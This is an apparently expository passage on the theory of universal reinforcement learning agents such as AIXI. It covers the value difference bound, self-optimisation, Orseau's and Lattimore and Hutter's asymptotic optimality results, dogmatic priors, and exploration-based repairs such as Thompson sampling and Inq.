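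We can check this with the two-action example. If the rival tries B once and then keeps the better action, its shortfall is 0 in the good environment and 0.6 in the bad one, so the weighted sum is 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54. In the good environment, AIξ can therefore fall at most 0.54/0.1 = 5.4 short of the optimum, for any n. Its actual shortfall is 5.2 at n = 13, the last horizon at which it avoids B, and 0 from n = 14 on. In the bad environment the limit is 0.54/0.9 = 0.6, which is exactly what AIξ loses once it tries B.

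The bound can also be very loose. With 1,000 possible answers of equal weight, a rival that tries them in order has an average shortfall of 499.5, so the bound on AIξ's shortfall is 499,500. But AIξ, like the rival, tries a new answer in each cycle until it finds the right one, so it makes at most 999 errors.

The value difference bound is the closest Hutter came to proving the conjecture that no program learns significantly faster than AIξ. If some policy falls short of the optimum by at most Δ(n) in every environment of M, AIξ falls short by at most Δ(n)/w(μ). Its average reward therefore converges at least as fast as that policy's, up to a constant factor. But with weights of 2^−K(μ), that factor is 2^K(μ), about a million for an environment with a 20-bit description. The corresponding bound for prediction contains only the logarithm of 1/w(μ).

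Hutter also notes that the theorem describes a series of agents, each designed for its own horizon n, rather than a single agent that improves with age. To cover a single agent, he gives the reward in cycle k a weight γₖ, with a finite sum over all cycles, and considers the weighted average of all future rewards. The proof is similar, but uses the current weight of μ instead of its initial weight. The bound would become useless if the current weight shrank to zero. Hutter shows that, with probability 1, the ratio of initial to current weight converges to a finite number, so the current weight stays above some positive limit.

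Jan Leike writes in his thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), that this version of the theorem has caused misunderstandings because Hutter's book is not explicit about which history the theorem refers to. The theorem requires the rival policies to approach the optimum from the history that actually occurred, even if a different policy produced it. AIξ then does well from that history. To conclude that AIξ does well when it acts alone, one must show that the rivals could take over from AIξ's own history and still approach the optimum. Hutter makes this point in a remark after the theorem in his 2002 paper, where he recommends proving the condition for all histories of actions.

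Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, show that self-optimisation differs from success on an agent's own history. Their agent, AIQI, predicts its future rewards directly, without a model of the environment. If its class of predictors contains the true one, suitable settings bring it as close as desired to the optimum on its own history. But it need not be self-optimising, whereas AIξ is self-optimising for any class of environments that allows it.

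### Ergodic environments and discounting

The theorem is useful only for classes that have a self-optimising policy. Hutter's main example is the class of ergodic Markov decision processes, in which some policy visits every state infinitely often with probability 1. The heaven and hell environments are also Markov decision processes, but not ergodic, because no action leads out of hell.

For ergodic processes, Hutter sketches a simple self-optimising policy. The agent acts at random for the first k of n cycles and records how often each action leads from one state to another. It then follows the policy that would be optimal if these frequencies were the true probabilities. The estimates have an error of about k^(−1/2), which lowers the average reward by a similar amount, and the random phase lowers it by at most k/n. The two losses balance when k is about n^(2/3), where each is about n^(−1/3).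 With a million cycles, the agent would explore for about 10,000 of them and fall short of the optimal reward by about 0.01 per cycle, multiplied by a constant that depends on the environment.

The theorem implies that AIξ is self-optimising for any finite or countable class of ergodic processes, and that for a finite class its average shortfall shrinks at least as fast as n^(−1/3). An infinite class has no such rate because the constants may grow without limit from one environment to the next. The result covers slot machines with unknown odds and many classification tasks. Hutter adds that repeated games and some environments with hidden states also allow self-optimising policies.

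For a single agent with discounted rewards, the theorem requires the ratio γₖ₊₁/γₖ to approach 1. The agent's effective horizon then grows without limit, so an exploration phase of fixed length uses up a share of the remaining weight that shrinks towards zero the later it begins. The weights 1/k² satisfy this condition. A hundred cycles of exploration use up about half of the remaining weight if they begin at cycle 100, but only about 1 per cent if they begin at cycle 10,000. Geometric discounting fails the condition because the ratio is a constant γ below 1. For γ = 0.99, a hundred cycles use up 63 per cent of the remaining weight whenever they begin.

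In the two-action example with geometric discounting, AIξ tries B only if the weight of the bad environment is below 0.4/(1 − 0.6γ). For γ = 0.9 this threshold is about 0.87, so an agent that starts with a weight of 0.9 uses A forever and loses 0.4 per cycle in the good environment. The threshold rises with γ but stays below 1, so for every γ some starting weight prevents the experiment. With discount weights 1/k², the same agent uses A for 25 cycles and tries B in cycle 26. It waits because a failed experiment counts for less later on, and it stops waiting when the reward it expects to miss by waiting is greater than the expected loss it avoids.

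Leike's thesis explains why the difficulty about histories does not arise for ergodic processes. The rival policies can ignore the history so far and explore from scratch at any time. As the horizon grows, the share of future reward lost this way tends to zero. The condition therefore holds for every history, including the one AIξ produces.

AIXI, however, mixes over the far larger class of all enumerable chronological semimeasures, which includes both heaven-and-hell environments because their programs are very short. No policy is self-optimising for both environments, so none is self-optimising for the whole class. The theorem's premise thus fails for AIXI, and the survey states that no universal model, AIXI included, can in general be self-optimising. In *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009), Hutter accordingly describes "a variant of AIXI" as self-optimising and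 AIXI itself only as Pareto optimal.

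## What later work showed about these optimality claims

In his book, Hutter conjectured that AIXI comes to act optimally on average in every computable environment. Laurent Orseau disproved this in 2010 and returned to the problem in *Asymptotic non-learnability of universal agents with computable horizon functions* (2013). Lattimore and Hutter explain in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (2011) that Orseau's proof covers every Bayesian agent with a fixed prior and relies mainly on showing that AIXI eventually stops exploring.

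These papers discount future rewards and scale the value of a policy to between 0 and 1. In each cycle, they measure the gap between the value of the agent's policy and the highest value any policy could achieve from the same history. Lattimore and Hutter call an agent strongly asymptotically optimal if this gap tends to zero in every environment of the class, and weakly asymptotically optimal if its average over the cycles so far does. A weakly optimal agent may keep making bad mistakes forever, as long as the fraction of cycles with such mistakes tends to zero.

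### Why AIXI stops exploring

In a small example of the mechanism, the action "up" always gives a reward of 1/2. In an ordinary environment, the action "down" always gives 0. For each T = 1, 2, 3, ..., there is a delayed environment in which down gives 0 before cycle T and 1 from cycle T on. The ordinary environment has weight 1/2 and delayed environment T has weight 2^−(T+1), so the weights add up to 1.

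If the agent tries down in cycle t and gets 0, it can rule out delayed environments 1 to t. The remaining ones then have a total probability of 1/(1 + 2ᵗ), and choosing up does not change this. A failed try forfeits a reward of 1/2. With a discount factor of 0.99, a successful try gains at most 50, because it adds 1/2 to every reward from then on. Another try can therefore be worthwhile only if the total probability is above 1/101. After a failed try in cycle 7 it is 1/129, so the agent never tries down again. In delayed environment 20, it therefore keeps choosing up forever and gets half the reward it could have had.

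The universal prior gives long delays more weight than this, but its weights also have a finite sum, so the total weight of all delays beyond cycle t shrinks to zero as t grows. The reward given up by a try stays the same. Orseau's 2013 abstract describes AIXI as sometimes suboptimal "in a certain sense", but adds that its behaviour is "still the most rational one". The example supports both descriptions, because the agent is right to stop given its weights, even though it may be wrong about the world.

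### What any agent can achieve

Lattimore and Hutter proved that no deterministic policy is strongly asymptotically optimal in the class of all deterministic computable environments, under any computable discounting. Suppose again that up gives 1/2 and down gives 0. An agent whose value approaches the optimal value must eventually stop making long runs of down. A second environment is identical up to that point, but afterwards a long enough run of down unlocks a reward of 1 for every further down. With a discount factor of 0.99, a run of 28 cycles without reward, followed by a reward of 1 in every later cycle, has a value of about 0.75. The agent sees the same rewards as in the first environment, so it never makes such a run, and its value is at most 0.5.

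Weak optimality is possible, but no computable deterministic policy achieves it. For any such policy, some environment computes the policy's next action and gives a reward of 1 only for a different action. The policy then gets no reward, although a reward of 1 was available in every cycle. Lattimore and Hutter do not find this very worrying, because the environment is about as complex as the policy. The result would matter more if the world contained an adversary or another learning agent.

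Whether an agent can be optimal also depends on the discounting. If cycle k has a weight of 1/(k(k+1)), half of the weight remaining at cycle t lies beyond cycle 2t. To find a reward that can only be unlocked by going down t times in a row, the agent would have to explore from cycle t to cycle 2t, and do so repeatedly. That keeps its average reward below the optimum, so even weak optimality is impossible with this discounting. Hutter's self-optimisation theorem for ergodic Markov decision processes, by contrast, requires a growing horizon such as this one.

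With geometric discounting, Lattimore and Hutter do construct a weakly optimal agent. It keeps a list of all deterministic computable environments and acts on the first one that fits its history. In cycle t, it also has a 1/t chance of starting a burst of about log t random actions. It explores in only about a hundred of the first million cycles. The bursts get longer, so they eventually uncover any reward within the agent's horizon.

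This agent bears directly on the conjecture in the two-page paper. Suppose we call a class of environments learnable if some policy is weakly asymptotically optimal for it. The deterministic computable environments are then learnable under geometric discounting. Because AIXI never learns them, the conjecture is false on this reading, however "significantly faster" is defined.

### Every policy is Pareto-optimal

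The proof that every policy is Pareto-optimal for the class of all computable environments also works by constructing an environment. Leike and Hutter take any policy π and any other policy that does better than π in some environment. Because the two policies differ, there is a shortest history after which they choose different actions. The constructed environment produces exactly the percepts of this history. If the next action is π's, the reward is 1 in every cycle from then on; otherwise it is always 0. In this environment π does better than the other policy, so the other policy does not do at least as well as π in every environment. Since this holds for every such policy, π is Pareto-optimal.

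This environment is computable even if π is not, because its program only has to contain a finite history and one action. It also has finitely many states, so Pareto optimality is just as trivial for much smaller classes of environments. An agent that always does nothing is Pareto-optimal, because for every agent that does act, there is an environment where that agent's first move ends all reward.

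Hutter's theorem on Pareto optimality remains true, but it does not distinguish AIXI from any other policy, because every policy is Pareto optimal for the universal class of environments. Catt (2022), in *On the Foundations of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, calls the criterion too weak to be useful. *Quantum AIXI* (2025) still describes AIXI as "Pareto-optimal and self-optimising", although no policy is self-optimising for the universal class.

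### A prior that experience cannot correct

Hutter based the conjecture partly on AIξ having no parameters to adjust. But Kolmogorov complexity depends on the choice of universal machine, which Hutter counted among the "unimportant details". The choice does matter little in prediction, because any universal machine can simulate any other with a program of fixed length. Changing the machine therefore changes K(μ), and with it the limit on mistakes, by at most a constant.

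Leike and Hutter proved that no such guarantee holds for AIXI. Their main construction, the dogmatic prior, starts from any universal mixture ξ, any computable policy π and any small number ε. They define an environment δ that produces percepts with the same probabilities as ξ for as long as the agent follows π. After the first deviation, δ gives a reward of 0 forever. Since π is computable, δ belongs to the class of enumerable chronological semimeasures. The new mixture is

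ξ′ = ½ · δ + (ε/2) · ξ

Every environment in the class keeps a positive weight, and the weights add up to no more than 1, so ξ′ is a valid universal mixture.

With ε = 0.01, δ has about 99 per cent of the total weight. On any history that π produces, δ and ξ give every percept the same probability, so their weights never change. If the agent continues with π, its expected value is the same under both. If it deviates, it gets 0 under δ and at most 1 under ξ, so the weighted average is at most 0.01/1.01, or about 0.0099. The agent therefore follows π as long as it expects a value above 0.01 from doing so.

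Experience can't correct this belief because only a deviation from π could produce evidence against it, and the belief makes deviating unattractive. A predictor doesn't have this problem because it sees every symbol whatever it predicts. Replacing ξ with ξ′ in a prediction task divides the guaranteed weight of each candidate by 200, so the limit on mistakes in a deterministic sequence rises by log₂ 200, or less than eight. An agent can lose far more, as in Leike and Hutter's example of a task with a reward of 1 for each correctly predicted bit. If π gets every third bit right, AIXI with the dogmatic prior for π also gets only a third right, while random guessing would get half.

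For an agent with a finite lifetime, such as the one in the two-page paper, any policy can be uniquely optimal under some universal prior. Leike and Hutter also construct an "indifference prior", under which every policy is optimal. The machine that defines this prior scrambles the agent's actions with random bits for the whole lifetime, so no action affects the expected rewards. They consider this machine unnatural, partly because all its programs are longer than the agent's lifetime.

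Allowing only natural machines would require a definition of "natural", and nobody has a satisfactory one. One could require that the machine and some reference machine can simulate each other with short programs. The dogmatic machine for ε = 0.01 can simulate the reference machine with only 7 extra bits. In the other direction, the program must include a description of π, which is short for a policy such as doing nothing. The test also leaves open which reference machine to use. Leike and Hutter mention that Markus Müller tried in 2010 to rank machines by how easily they simulate one another, but failed because the stationary distribution he was looking for does not exist.

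Balanced Pareto optimality depends on the machine too. It is equivalent to having the highest possible value under ξ, which Shane Legg and Hutter proposed in 2007 as a measure of intelligence. *From AGI to ASI* describes AIXI as the upper bound of this measure by definition, but that holds only if the agent and the measure use the same prior. Whatever first action AIXI takes, there is an environment in which that action leads to a reward of 0 forever and any other first action leads to a reward of 1 forever. If a second universal prior gives this environment a weight of 0.99, AIXI scores at most 0.01 by that prior, and any policy with a different first action scores at least 0.99.

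Hutter's result for classes of ergodic Markov decision processes is unaffected, because it holds for any positive weights. But AIXI's class also contains δ, so a dogmatic prior can keep AIXI in any loop that gives some reward, even when the true environment is ergodic.

Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI may still serve as "a gold standard for AI", but only as a "relative theory" that depends on the choice of machine. The abstract of the 2024 textbook by Hutter, Quarel and Catt, *An Introduction to Universal Artificial Intelligence*, omits this qualification. It calls AIXI "the theoretical gold standard for intelligent behavior" and an agent that "learns to act optimally in unknown environments". The claim about learning to act optimally is too strong for the universal class, given Orseau's result.

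### Exploration as a repair, and its price

Leike and Hutter attribute the problem to a lack of exploration, since an agent that discounts the future has to start collecting rewards before its experience outweighs its prior. One remedy is to make the agent optimistic, so that it acts as if one of the more favourable environments it has not ruled out were true. Another is to add exploration to a Bayesian agent, as Tor Lattimore's BayesExp (2013) does. BayesExp is weakly asymptotically optimal for any choice of universal machine, provided that its horizon grows more slowly than its age. In *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents*, Orseau (2011) instead changed the agent's goal to exploration alone, and proved that the resulting agent is strongly asymptotically optimal with respect to that goal for a class of horizons.

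Thompson sampling is a simpler repair. *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (2016), by Leike and colleagues, describes an agent that draws one environment at random, with probabilities equal to the current weights. The agent follows the best policy for that environment for one effective horizon, a period long enough to contain most of the discount weight, and then draws again. In the example with delayed environments, if environment 20 is the true one, its weight never falls below 2^−21, about one in two million. Each draw selects it with at least that probability, so after cycle 20 the agent will eventually try down and discover the higher reward. The wait may be very long, and the theorem gives no rate of convergence.

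Thompson sampling is asymptotically optimal in mean, which means the expected gap tends to zero in every environment of the class. Equivalently, for any ε above 0, the probability of a gap larger than ε tends to zero. The agent is not strongly optimal. Leike and colleagues give an example in which it commits to fruitless exploration infinitely often, and the gap reappears each time.

They also bound the agent's regret, the total reward it misses compared with the best policy. Under some conditions on the discounting, the average regret per cycle tends to zero if the environment is recoverable. An environment is recoverable if the reward lost by switching late from the worst policy to the best one shrinks over time. The heaven-and-hell environments are not recoverable. Geometric discounting makes recoverability hard to achieve, because its horizon does not grow and recovery would have to become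 ever faster.

The 2016 paper left open whether a random agent could be strongly optimal. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) showed that one can be, for bounded horizons, by constructing an agent called Inq. Inq explores in "expeditions" that maximise the information it expects to gain, and its probability of exploring tends to zero. Lattimore and Hutter's impossibility proof does not apply to Inq. The proof uses a second environment that must start to differ from the first at a fixed time, and there is no fixed time after which a random agent stops exploring.

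| Type of asymptotic optimality | What must tend to zero | Known results |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | The gap, with probability 1 | Impossible for deterministic agents; Inq achieves it with a bounded horizon |
| In mean | The expected gap | Thompson sampling achieves it |
| Weak | The average gap over all cycles, with probability 1 | BayesExp achieves it for suitable horizons; AIXI does not |

Kim and Lee use plain random exploration at a constant rate. With a discount factor of 0.99, their theorem for AIQI guarantees a long-run gap of at most 0.1 only if at most one action in 10,000 is random. They also repair an earlier optimality proof for Self-AIXI, a variant of AIXI that predicts its own actions instead of planning. The original proof relied on assumptions that they consider unjustified, and adding random exploration makes these assumptions unnecessary.

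All these agents must take risks to achieve their guarantees. The "Try Everything" lemma in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) assumes that the true environment offers no way to reach nearly perfect reward. Under this assumption, for any computable deterministic policy, any number of cycles m and any recognisable situation that keeps recurring, a weakly asymptotically optimal agent will infinitely often follow that policy for m cycles from that situation. If it ever stopped, it would fail to be optimal in an environment where following the policy once more from that situation leads to maximal reward forever.

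Some of the policies the agent must try may destroy it. Catt's thesis, which includes this work, concludes that every asymptotically optimal agent will eventually be incapacitated, which he describes as essentially dying. Like Hutter's own measure in the heaven-and-hell example, the criterion does not count this as a failure. AIXI's tendency not to explore therefore looks less like a defect, although with a bad prior it can be just as harmful. Catt and his co-authors propose an agent called Mentee, which explores by following a human mentor's policy and asks for help less often as it learns. Mentee is not asymptotically optimal, but it outperformed the asymptotically optimal agents in experiments on a grid with traps.

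### When the environment contains other agents

Hutter defended his assumption that μ belongs to M on the grounds that physics is computable, but AIXI itself is not computable. An environment that contains a second AIXI is therefore generally outside the class that the first one mixes over. Enlarging the class does not solve this by itself, because an agent that mixes over a larger class is usually harder to compute than the environments in it. To learn to predict other agents, a Bayesian agent must give their actual policies a positive prior probability, and game theorists call the difficulty of meeting this condition the grain of truth problem.

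Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, presents a formal solution based on reflective oracles. These are hypothetical devices that answer questions about programs, including programs that consult the same device, and they answer at random where a definite answer would lead to a contradiction. The resulting class of environments includes agents that reason about the class itself. Leike proves that agents using Thompson sampling over this class converge to an approximate Nash equilibrium in any unknown computable multi-agent environment, meaning that no agent can gain more than a small amount by changing its policy alone.

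A related difficulty arises when an agent has to predict itself. AIXI avoids this by planning its own actions and predicting only the environment. Kim and Lee's AIQI predicts its own future rewards, which depend on its future policy, so it needs a grain of truth even when it acts alone. Reflective oracles can supply one, and Kim and Lee show that several such agents also converge to an approximate Nash equilibrium. Both convergence results rely on agents that explore at random, so neither applies to AIXI as Hutter defined it.
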